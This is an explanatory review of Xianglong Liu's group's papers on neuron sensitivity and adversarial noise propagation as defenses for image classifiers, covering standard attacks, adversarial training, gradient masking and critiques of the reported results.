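# Xianglong Liu's group on adversarial defenses: neuron sensitivity and adversarial noise propagation

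## The two papers and the problem they address

Neuron sensitivity and adversarial noise propagation are two approaches to a well-known weakness of image classifiers, programs that assign photographs to categories such as "ship" or "frog". An attacker can make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Xianglong Liu's group at Beihang University in Beijing released both approaches as preprints in September 2019. Many defenses of the time worked on the input, either by cleaning up the picture before classification or by adding attacked pictures to the training set. Liu's group looked for the cause in the intermediate results that a classifier computes before it reaches an answer.

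Some neurons, the individual units inside a network, change much more than others under attack. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2021) argues that these neurons contribute most to the wrong answer, and that training them to stay steady makes the whole classifier harder to fool. Its training method is called Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing (SNS). In *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) propose Adversarial Noise Propagation (ANP), which adds adversarial noise to the inner stages of the network during training. (Other papers use ANP for unrelated pruning methods.) They claim that ANP protects against both attacks and ordinary image damage such as blur, snow or random noise.

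Both claims are specific enough to test. If the most changeable neurons are the weak point, steadying them should help more than steadying the same number of neurons picked at random. If the inner stages matter in the way ANP assumes, moving the noise from one stage to another should change how robust the network becomes. Anyone who has the trained networks can also attack them, including with stronger methods than their designers tried.

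### Inside an image classifier

A computer stores a color photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each consists of 3,072 numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to compute a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

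It does this in stages called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A convolutional layer uses filters, which are small grids of numbers (often 3 by 3) that slide across the image. At each position, the computer multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge, and small or negative elsewhere. The sums from one filter form a new grid, called a channel, that maps where the pattern occurs. A layer has many filters and so many channels. The first layer of VGG-16, a network that appears in both papers, has 64. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, and the next layer's filters run over all the channels together, which lets them respond to combinations of patterns.

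In the two Beihang papers, a "neuron" is one such channel, though elsewhere the word often means a single number. For a CIFAR-10 picture, one neuron in the first layer of VGG-16 holds 1,024 numbers. The layers between the picture and the final scores are the hidden layers, and VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional ones. Early layers, near the input, tend to respond to edges and textures, while late layers, near the output, respond more to features of particular classes. The words "top" and "bottom" are confusing here because one paper uses "top" for the late layers and the other uses it for the early ones.

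Training sets the numbers in the filters, which are called weights. It uses a measure of error called the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, works from the output back towards the input, and it can continue all the way to the picture's pixels. An attacker can use the resulting pixel gradient to tell which way to change each pixel value to raise the loss.

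### Adversarial examples and attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance but that the classifier labels differently from the original's true label. The usual distance in this literature is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget, ε, caps that change. With ε = 8, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 0.031. A common alternative, ℓ2, measures the overall size of the change, so it permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay nearly the same.

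A change of 8 on a scale of 255 can matter partly because there are so many pixels. Take a toy classifier in which a class score responds to each of the 3,072 numbers at a rate of 0.01 per unit, rising with some and falling with others. Random changes of plus or minus 8 mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 4. An attacker of this classifier only needs to find which sign lowers the score for each number. The effects then add up, and the score falls by 3,072 × 8 × 0.01, or about 246.

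Researchers had fooled spam filters with altered inputs by 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In 2013 two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, independently showed how to find such inputs by gradient methods. Goodfellow and colleagues then introduced a very cheap version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

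1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Add ε where the sign is positive, subtract ε where it is negative, and cut off anything that falls outside 0 to 255.

In symbols, with $x$ for the image, $y$ for its label and $\ell$ for the loss:

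$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\big)$$

FGSM has an obvious limitation. A gradient describes the network only in the immediate neighborhood of the image, and real networks, unlike the toy one, are not straight lines. A single step of 8 can overshoot the region where the signs were right. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

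$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ stands for the projection, which moves any value that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. Say the budget is 8 and the step size 2. A pixel that starts at 120 and goes up every time reaches 128 after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. Other pixels may turn round midway, as the gradient changes sign. The number of steps matters a good deal for how far to trust a result: Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent, as many as it took for the attack to converge. (The name is a little misleading. NIST describes PGD as minimizing a loss, but that has to mean the attacker's own objective, since the classifier's loss goes up.)

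Both Beihang papers also use the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which balances the size of the change against its effect on the classifier's scores to look for a small change that produces a wrong answer.

These attacks need gradients, so the attacker must have the network itself. NIST calls attacks with full knowledge of the system white-box attacks. Few real attackers know this much, but studying white-box attacks tests a defense against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the network's internals. The attacker can train a substitute network, attack it, and try the resulting images on the target, since adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The attacker can also send the target many slightly different images and use its outputs to work out which changes help. According to NIST, recent query attacks typically need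 fewer than a thousand queries.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is one of the few defenses that have held up over time. The idea is to attack the network while it learns and to train it on the attacked images with their correct labels. Madry and colleagues gave the idea its standard form, which Athalye and colleagues write as a min-max problem:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{X}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^N} \ell(x + \delta;\, y;\, F_\theta) \right]$$

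$F_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation, a list of $N$ changes (one for each number in the image), none larger than ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation that makes the loss as high as possible for a given image and network. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that highest loss over the training set $\mathcal{X}$. The outer minimum is the designer's problem of choosing weights that make this average as low as possible.

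Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice PGD approximates the solution. For each batch of training images, PGD perturbs the images to attack the current network, and the weights then move one step to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. This takes a lot of computation, since ten PGD steps add ten gradient computations to every update. It also usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. The protection is partly specific to the kind of attack used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training on ℓ∞ perturbations gives only limited robustness under other distances. The Beihang papers call adversarial training on PGD examples PAT and use it as the main baseline for both of their methods.

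The formula contains a change at the input and a loss at the output but no term for the hidden layers, and both papers start from this omission. Two networks could reach the same adversarial loss through quite different computations in their hidden layers.

### Gradient masking

A defense can score well against FGSM and PGD through gradient masking, which makes adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find without removing them. For example, a classifier might first round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 20. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero nearly everywhere, and FGSM and PGD leave the image as it was. But a change of 8 can still move many pixels to the next multiple, so adversarial examples may well exist within the budget.

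Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the designers had set. For defenses with an operation like the rounding above, Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally in the forward direction and replaced that operation with a smooth approximation in the backward direction. For defenses that randomize the image or the network, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not depend on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

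The same paper gives a list of warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, though the iterative attack should be strictly stronger.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, though the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images. (With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture altogether.)
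- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successful attacks.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can mask its gradients without showing any of these five signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not characterize all cases, but researchers had begun to treat defenses that showed none of them as sound. The 2022 argument concerns defenses that inject random noise into the network. The noise in ANP is adversarial and is part of the training procedure, so the finding isn't direct evidence against ANP. But it does mean that passing the checklist isn't enough to show that a defense is free of masking.

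An attacker needs only one working method to break a defense, so the defender has to show that no method works. Robust accuracy should therefore be measured over many attacks, counting an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all of them. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images and attack B on 45, with 20 images in common. Tested separately, the attacks give robust accuracies of 60% and 55%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 65 images, which leaves 35%. AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that later became a standard test, combines results in this way, but it appeared only in 2020, after both Beihang preprints. NIST goes further and asks for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the particular defense. It cites a history of defenses that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, including thirteen that Tramèr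 and colleagues circumvented in a single study.

### Authorship, publication and the shared idea

The group posted the two preprints to arXiv within days of each other in September 2019; the one on ANP is dated 19 September. *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* published both papers in volume 30. The neuron sensitivity paper went online in December 2020, and *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* followed in 2021.

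The two papers' author lists overlap heavily. Chongzhi Zhang and Aishan Liu share first authorship of the neuron sensitivity paper. Aishan Liu is first author of the ANP paper and Zhang is third, and Xianglong Liu is the corresponding author of both papers. Junfeng He is last in an early listing of the ANP paper, but Dacheng Tao is last in later records.

The two papers also share the idea that a robust model is one whose hidden layers change little under attack. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so if an attack leaves the last hidden layer unchanged, the scores and the answer cannot change either. But a hidden layer can also change a great deal without harm, if the change does not affect later layers. Stability is also not enough by itself, since a network that produced the same output for every picture would be perfectly stable but useless. Any method built on the idea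 has to keep hidden layers stable under attack while still letting them respond to real differences between pictures.

That makes it important to know which neurons and layers need to be steady. Steadiness may be needed in all neurons or only in the small share that react most strongly to an attack. The two papers differ on which layers matter, since SNS concentrates on late layers and ANP on early ones.

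## Measuring how neurons react to adversarial images

To find out which neurons need steadying, Liu's group first had to put a number on how much each one changes. Neuron sensitivity, the measure in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, compares a neuron's output on a clean image with its output on the attacked version of the same image. Since a neuron here is a whole channel, each output is a grid of numbers. The calculation subtracts one grid from the other, drops the minus signs, averages over the positions in the grid, and then averages over all the images:

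$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{NP}\sum_{i}\sum_{p}\big|a_p(x_i) - a_p(x_i')\big|$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ clean images, $x_i'$ is its adversarial version, and $a_p$ is the neuron's output at position $p$ of a grid with $P$ positions.

For example, suppose a neuron with four positions outputs (2, 3, 0, 1) on one clean image and (2.5, 2, 0, 2) on the attacked version. The absolute differences are 0.5, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2.5, so the neuron's sensitivity for this image is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. The neurons with the highest sensitivity in a layer are called its sensitive neurons. With the usual cut-off of 10%, the first layer of VGG-16 has about six of them.

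Outputs run on different scales in different layers, so 0.625 may be a large change in one layer and a trivial one in another. To compare layers, the group divides the total change by the total size of the clean output. The result is the sensitivity ratio:

$$\text{sensitivity ratio} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_{p}|a_p(x_i) - a_p(x_i')|}{\sum_{p}|a_p(x_i)|}$$

In the example the clean output adds up to 6, so the ratio is 2.5 / 6 = 0.417. Both numbers depend on the attack that produced the adversarial images. The group mostly used PGD, and another attack or budget could pick out different neurons.

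### Sensitive neurons and the wrong answer

The group then tested whether the sensitive neurons contribute to the wrong answer. They looked at the last hidden layer, where contributions are easy to calculate because each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs. A neuron's contribution to a class score is its output multiplied by its weight for that class.

The test used a targeted form of PGD, which pushes images towards a class the attacker chooses. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the group took validation images from the other nine, attacked VGG-16 until it assigned them to the target class, and ranked the neurons separately by sensitivity and by contribution to the target's score. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 and averaged 0.428. The group repeated the test with ResNet-18 on 200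 classes from ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs. The correlation there was above 0.40 for more than half of the classes.

The correlation of 0.428 is moderate, weaker than the group implies by claiming that sensitive neurons contribute most to the wrong answer. Its square is 0.18, so one ranking accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Some of the correlation may also come from the size of the neurons' outputs. A neuron with generally large outputs can change a lot and adds a lot to the scores, so it can rank high on both lists even if the attack makes no special use of it. Ranking by the sensitivity ratio would have reduced this effect, but the group ranked by raw sensitivity.

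They also compared the top 20 neurons on each list, using a similarity score based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. The average score was 0.554, which is hard to interpret. The printed formula divides the number of edits by the combined length of the lists and subtracts the result from 1. Two lists of 20 with nothing in common need 20 substitutions, so they would still score 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. The lowest reported score is 0.46, below that minimum, so the group's code presumably counted edits differently.

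In a second experiment, the group multiplied the outputs of the 10% most sensitive neurons in VGG-16 by a factor β. As a control, they damped the same number of randomly chosen other neurons and averaged the results over three draws. At β = 0.95 the two networks did about equally well on clean images, but damping the sensitive neurons gave slightly better accuracy under mild attacks (FGSM and PGD with a budget of 2). Stronger damping reversed the result. At around β = 0.7 the network with damped sensitive neurons could no longer classify even clean images, while the control still worked.

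So the neurons that react most to an attack also seem to carry much of the information the network needs for ordinary pictures, which is a reason to stabilize them, as SNS does, rather than remove them. But output size complicates this experiment too. Multiplying outputs by 0.7 takes more away from a neuron with large outputs, and the group chose the control neurons at random without matching them for output size.

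### Sensitivity after adversarial training

If sensitive neurons make a network vulnerable, a robust network should have less sensitive neurons. The group compared an ordinary VGG-16 with an adversarially trained one (PAT). Under a PGD attack with a budget of 8, the ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0.1% and the PAT network had 37.2%. The PAT network's neurons were less sensitive in every layer they plotted. They found the same pattern with Inception-V3 and with ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

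The difference also shows up in the sensitivity ratio, so smaller outputs overall can't explain it. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the ratio before ReLU was 1.88 for the ordinary network and 0.66 for the PAT network. Under PGD, the ratio tended to grow from layer to layer in both networks, but faster in the ordinary one. Under random noise, the ordinary network's ratio instead peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly, then climbed steadily. The group's explanation is that the early filters, which respond to fine detail, are sensitive to this kind of noise.

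This comparison supports the link between sensitivity and robustness but doesn't show whether low sensitivity causes robustness or results from it. A network whose outputs stay the same under attack will usually have fairly steady late layers, whatever made it robust. Training a network for low sensitivity and then attacking it is a more direct test.

### Does ReLU amplify the error?

The group also measured the ratio before and after each ReLU, the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. It shot up at every ReLU they list and came down again at the next convolution. They concluded that ReLU layers amplify the error and that convolutional layers do the opposite. These are their figures for the twelfth convolutional layer of VGG-16:

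| Network and point of measurement | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before ReLU | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| Ordinary, after ReLU | 5.43 | 20.60 | 19.24 | 20.59 |
| PAT, before ReLU | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| PAT, after ReLU | 0.48 | 1.08 | 2.37 | 4.05 |

The paper does not discuss a problem with this conclusion, which is that ReLU cannot make the difference between the clean and attacked values larger. ReLU leaves the difference unchanged if both values are positive, reduces it to zero if both are negative, and keeps only the positive part if one is positive and the other negative. The numerator can therefore only shrink or stay the same. If nothing else happens between the two measurements, the jump has to come from the denominator, which is the size of the clean output.

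Here is an invented example of how this can happen. Suppose a neuron's output before ReLU is (−3, −2, 0.1, −1) on the clean image and (−2, −2.5, 1.1, −1) on the attacked one. The absolute changes sum to 2.5 and the absolute clean values sum to 6.1, so the ratio is 0.41. After ReLU, the outputs are (0, 0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.1, 0). The total change falls to 1, but the clean total falls to 0.1, so the ratio rises about 24-fold, to 10.

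This is probably common in late layers, where many neurons respond to features of particular classes and output little or nothing for other images. A few images with a clean output close to zero can then dominate the average. If the clean output is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. The reported figures seem to fit this pattern. Before ReLU, the ordinary network's ratio rises smoothly with the budget. After ReLU, it jumps from 5.43 to 20.60 between the first two budgets and then varies between about 17 and 21.

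Batch normalization could also contribute. It recenters and rescales each neuron's output, and many versions of VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 apply it between the convolution and the ReLU. If the group's network did, one of their two measurements came before both steps and the other came after, and the rescaling can enlarge a difference. Measuring plain neuron sensitivity before and after each step would show whether it does.

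The high ratios may still matter, because the next layer receives only the ReLU's output, and in the invented example nearly all of that output comes from the attack. But in that case the ReLU has removed more of the clean signal than of the error, rather than amplified the error.

### An earlier version of the same measure

Liu's group writes that, to the best of its knowledge, it was the first to study adversarial robustness using neuron sensitivities. A month before its preprint, in August 2019, Madaan and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning*, had defined almost the same quantity under the name "vulnerability":

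$$v(z) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|z^{\text{clean}} - z^{\text{adv}}\big|$$

Here $z$ is a single feature value inside the network. Averaging $v$ over the positions in a channel gives neuron sensitivity. Madaan and Hwang also regarded vulnerable hidden features as the main cause of adversarial examples, but in their method the network learns, during adversarial training, a mask that switches those features off. They did not anticipate SNS in the August version, because it has no penalty on changes in the remaining features. A later version, with Shin as a third author, added such a penalty.

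The measure itself was not new in September 2019, but the earlier work had appeared only a month before, so the group quite likely invented it independently. The final version of the neuron sensitivity paper came out more than a year later and repeats the claim to be first without discussing the earlier work.

Madaan and Hwang's results also give a separate check on the link with robustness. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered average vulnerability from 0.293 to 0.125 and raised white-box robust accuracy from 12.8% to 48.9%. Their two pruned networks went further, with vulnerabilities of 0.090 and 0.077 and robust accuracies of 55.3% and 52.1%. (The less vulnerable of the two was the less accurate.)

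One network in the comparison does not fit the pattern. An adversarially trained Bayesian network, which draws its weights at random from learned distributions, had a vulnerability of 0.315, higher than the undefended network's, yet its robust accuracy was 51.6%. The random draws may have inflated the vulnerability figure, since its outputs can differ between two runs on the same picture. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer robustness directly from the measure.

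### How far a neuron has to move

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, object to measures of this kind because the measures assume a particular attack. They include the Beihang preprint among the works that rely on PGD within a particular type of perturbation budget. Their alternative, which assumes no attack, measures how much one neuron's output would have to change, with all the others held fixed, to change the network's prediction, and a neuron is sensitive if a small change is enough.

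They calculate this distance, Δ, only for the last hidden layer, where it has a simple formula:

$$\Delta = \frac{s_y - s_{\hat y}}{W_{\hat y} - W_y}$$

The numerator is the lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival class $\hat y$, and the denominator is the difference between the neuron's weights for the two classes. Suppose the scores are 10 and 7, and the neuron's weight is 0.5 for the correct class and 2 for the rival. Then Δ is 3 / 1.5 = 2. Raising the neuron's output by 2 adds 1 to the correct score and 4 to the rival's, which brings both to 11, and any further increase changes the model's prediction.

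An attack on a single neuron succeeds if it moves the neuron far enough. The Beihang measure captures how far the attack moves the neuron, and Δ captures how far the neuron would have to move for the attack to succeed. If an attack moves a neuron by 0.6, that change is harmless on its own when the neuron would have to move by 5, but not when 0.5 is enough.

Suri and Evans compared an ordinary VGG-19 with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10 and found that the rescaled values of Δ had similar distributions. This result and the Beihang finding that adversarial training lowers sensitivity everywhere can both be true, because the training may make neurons harder to move without changing how far they would have to move.

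The two groups agree more closely on the effect of losing sensitive neurons. Suri and Evans hoped that pruning them would improve robustness, but removing the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the features, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. This fits the damping experiment, even though the two groups use different measures to identify sensitive neurons. Madaan and Hwang did gain robustness from pruning, but their networks learned the mask and the weights together and so could adapt to the pruning.

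Suri and Evans also used their measure to build an attack. Within the usual limit on pixel changes, it searches for a change to the image that imitates the effect of moving one chosen neuron by its Δ. The attacker tries the 16 most sensitive neurons one at a time and succeeds if any of them works. Against an ordinary network, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images, the same rate as PGD.

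They then trained a network with a penalty that stops any one neuron from having too much influence on the scores, without any adversarial training. It kept 92.9% accuracy on clean images, against 93.0% for the ordinary network. Attack success rates at a budget of 8 were as follows:

| CIFAR-10 network | PGD | 16-neuron attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarially trained (ℓ∞) | 50.7% | 47.9% |
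| Neuron penalty | 49.5% | 66.9% |

Suri and Evans present the penalty as slightly better than adversarial training, and it is against PGD. But adversarial training does much better against the attack on single neurons. PGD missed many adversarial examples that this cruder attack found, even with 100 steps and 20 restarts, which points to gradient masking. A penalty on neurons can evidently make a network harder for PGD to attack without making it equally robust to other attacks. SNS also penalizes the behavior of neurons, but it keeps adversarial training, which lowers the risk of this problem. Liu's group did not report any attack aimed at the neurons that SNS had stabilized.

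### Later use of the measure

Liu's group later made neuron sensitivity one of 23 metrics in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), arguing that accuracy under attack gives an incomplete picture. Their main example is TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. They write that TRADES ranks high on accuracy under attack but is "not strong enough" on neuron sensitivity.

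A defense like that would be a good argument for measuring both, but their own figures make TRADES a doubtful example. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 36.7%, compared with 35.1% for standard adversarial training and 39.8% and 55.5% for two other variants, ALP and AWP, so it was third of four on accuracy as well. The sensitivity results appear only as curves on a graph, so the size of any shortfall is hard to judge.

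Outside the group, Huawei (2023) built a function called neuron sensitivity into MindArmour, its toolkit for testing the security of AI models. The code differs from the published formula in two ways. First, it averages each channel over its positions before comparing the clean and attacked outputs, so rises and falls within a channel cancel out. In the example at the start of this section, the clean average is 1.5 and the attacked average is 1.625, which gives a sensitivity of 0.125 instead of the formula's 0.625. A neuron whose pattern only shifted to another part of the picture would score zero. Second, the code adds up the changes over all images instead of averaging them, so the result grows with the size of the test set. MindArmour's values are therefore not comparable with those in the paper, and the two methods could rank neurons differently.

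Two papers from 2025 pursue related ideas. *NCCR* (2025) builds a robustness measure on neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold. *NAT* (2025), which is closer to Suri and Evans, trains a separate generator of adversarial images for each target neuron, to fool other networks too. The Beihang group's work on self-driving cars, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), cites the neuron sensitivity paper among earlier robustness research but does not use the measure.

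The most similar recent method adds noise to a network's hidden layers. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) compare neurons' outputs on clean and modified images, as Liu's group did, but they record how the neurons vary together and shape the noise to match. Noise modeled on one kind of adversarial attack could also protect against others, but noise modeled on natural changes to images transferred poorly. The transfer between attacks partly answers Suri and Evans's objection, since it suggests that neurons' reactions to one attack can hold information about their reactions to another.

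## How well the two training methods resist attack

Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing (SNS) turns neuron sensitivity from a measurement into a training target. Before training, Liu's group attacks an ordinary network with PGD and lists the 10% most sensitive neurons in each chosen layer. Training then minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda \sum_{l \in S}\,\sum_{m \in \Omega_l} \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\big|a_{m,p}(x) - a_{m,p}(x')\big|$$

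$\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $S$ is the set of chosen layers, and $\Omega_l$ is the list of sensitive neurons in layer $l$. The remaining term adds up neuron sensitivity for a single image over the listed neurons, weighted by λ. With λ = 5, the neuron in the earlier example, whose output changed by 0.625 on average, would add about 3.1 to the loss. Training can reduce that amount by making the neuron's outputs on the clean and attacked images more alike. The network could also do this by giving the same output for every image, which would be useless, but the adversarial loss prevents that.

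For VGG-16, the group used λ = 5 and the last six convolutional layers. These layers have 512 neurons each, and the penalty covers about 300 of the 3,072 in total. The group kept the weights of the earlier layers fixed.

### What the SNS controls show

*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* compares SNS with PAT and with adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which penalizes differences in the final scores instead of the hidden layers. It also includes two controls, one that stabilizes every neuron in the chosen layers and one that stabilizes a random 10%. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, with a budget of 8 for FGSM, PGD and NAttack (a black-box attack):

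| VGG-16 network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | C&W | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1 | 29.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAT | 85.1 | 49.6 | 37.4 | 13.4 | 42.6 |
| ALP | 84.4 | 48.5 | 36.5 | 13.8 | 43.1 |
| SNS, sensitive neurons | 86.0 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 15.3 | 44.5 |
| SNS, all neurons | 85.2 | 50.4 | 37.9 | 14.3 | 43.4 |
| SNS, random neurons | 83.5 | 49.5 | 35.5 | 13.8 | 43.3 |

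SNS beat PAT under all six attacks the group tried, by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points, and was also slightly more accurate on clean images. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, its accuracy under PGD was 13.0%, compared with 11.4% for PAT. The results show none of the usual signs of gradient masking, since PGD does more damage than FGSM and white-box PGD does more than the black-box attacks. But the group never ran PGD for more than ten steps.

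The controls matter more than the comparison with PAT, because they test whether the choice of neurons makes a difference. Stabilizing the sensitive 10% of neurons worked better than stabilizing all of them, and much better than stabilizing a random 10%. Only the random control has error bars (±0.3 points over three repeats). If the other networks vary by about as much from run to run, the differences are too large to be due to chance.

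These results could still have other causes. The penalty is a sum, so including all neurons gives it ten times as many terms. The group mentions no separate tuning of λ for this control, and a value that suits 300 neurons may be too strong for 3,000. In the random control, the penalty may have been too weak, since neurons that barely change under attack contribute little to it.

Surprisingly, stabilizing random neurons gave a worse result than PAT, which stabilizes none. The group suggests that ordinary neurons add meaningless gradients to the training. Another possible explanation is that adjusting only the late layers, as SNS does, somewhat reduces robustness regardless of the penalty. A network trained with the same restriction but no penalty would settle the question, but the group's results don't include one. If the restriction does reduce robustness, stabilizing sensitive neurons helps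 by more than the two-point gain over PAT.

The PAT baseline is uncertain. In the group's paper on Adversarial Noise Propagation (ANP), PAT on the same network and dataset scores 41.4% under PGD rather than 37.4%, with clean accuracy of 83.1%. This four-point difference between the two PAT results is almost twice the gain from SNS. The experiment therefore gives moderate support to the idea that the most changeable neurons are the ones to stabilize, and weaker support to the claim that SNS improves on well-tuned adversarial training.

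### How ANP adds its noise

ANP trains on clean images only and puts the attack inside the network. For each mini-batch (the small group of images used in one training step), it works as follows:

1. Run the images through the network and backpropagate the loss. This gives the gradient for the weights and, along the way, the gradient for every hidden layer's output.
2. Update the weights. For each chosen layer, also store some noise that points in the direction that would raise the loss.
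3. Run the same images through again, adding the stored noise to each layer's output just before ReLU.
4. Backpropagate the new loss, update the weights and the noise, and repeat until the mini-batch has had k passes.

The noise $r$ in a layer starts at zero and changes on each pass according to

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,r_t + \frac{s}{k}\cdot\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient for that layer's output, $s$ is the total step size and η controls how quickly old noise fades. Suppose $s$ is 0.3, k is 3, and the norm $\lVert g_t \rVert$ is the largest entry of the gradient. The hidden value with the largest gradient then moves by 0.1 on each pass, and a value with half that gradient moves by 0.05. After training, the network runs without any noise.

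A single pass of ANP adds almost no computation, because backpropagation has to compute the hidden gradients anyway. Liu and colleagues write that ANP introduces no additional computations, but k passes take about k times as long as one. The method needs more than one pass, because with k = 1 it did about as well as adversarial training on FGSM images, and far worse than with k = 3. Three passes still take much less computation than PAT, which needs eleven gradient computations for each weight update when it uses ten-step PGD.

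*Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of storing gradients to perturb hidden layers. Its method perturbs each mini-batch with gradients from the previous one, so it needs no extra passes, but the noise was computed for different images, whereas ANP computes the noise for the same images it perturbs. The earlier method was mainly meant to improve accuracy on clean images, which it did, reaching 91.2% against 88.7% for FGSM training on the input. Under the strongest FGSM attack they tried, though, training on the input did better, at 77.1% against 68.4%. Liu's group compared ANP with the earlier method only on black-box attacks, where ANP did better.

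### ANP under white-box attack

These are the group's white-box results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, in percent. BIM is essentially PGD and is run here for only five steps. Ensemble training uses FGSM images generated using several networks, and free training uses each backward pass to update both the weights and a perturbation of the input.

| VGG-16 network | Clean | PGD | BIM, 5 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
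| Ordinary | 92.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| PAT | 83.1 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| FGSM training | 86.1 | 8.1 | 24.5 | 31.6 |
| Ensemble training | 87.5 | 9.9 | 37.6 | 35.2 |
| Free training | 88.9 | 38.2 | 41.2 | 42.3 |
| Random resizing | 85.2 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 34.2 |
| ANP | 91.7 | 28.9 | 43.5 | 48.1 |

ANP loses almost no clean accuracy, which is unusual for a defense. But under PGD it scores 12.5 points below PAT, and on ResNet-18 the gap is about the same (29.9% against 41.9%). The group acknowledges a slight weakness to PGD only on ImageNet, where the gap is 1.3 points (27.4% against 28.7%). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the two methods tie at 59.1%.

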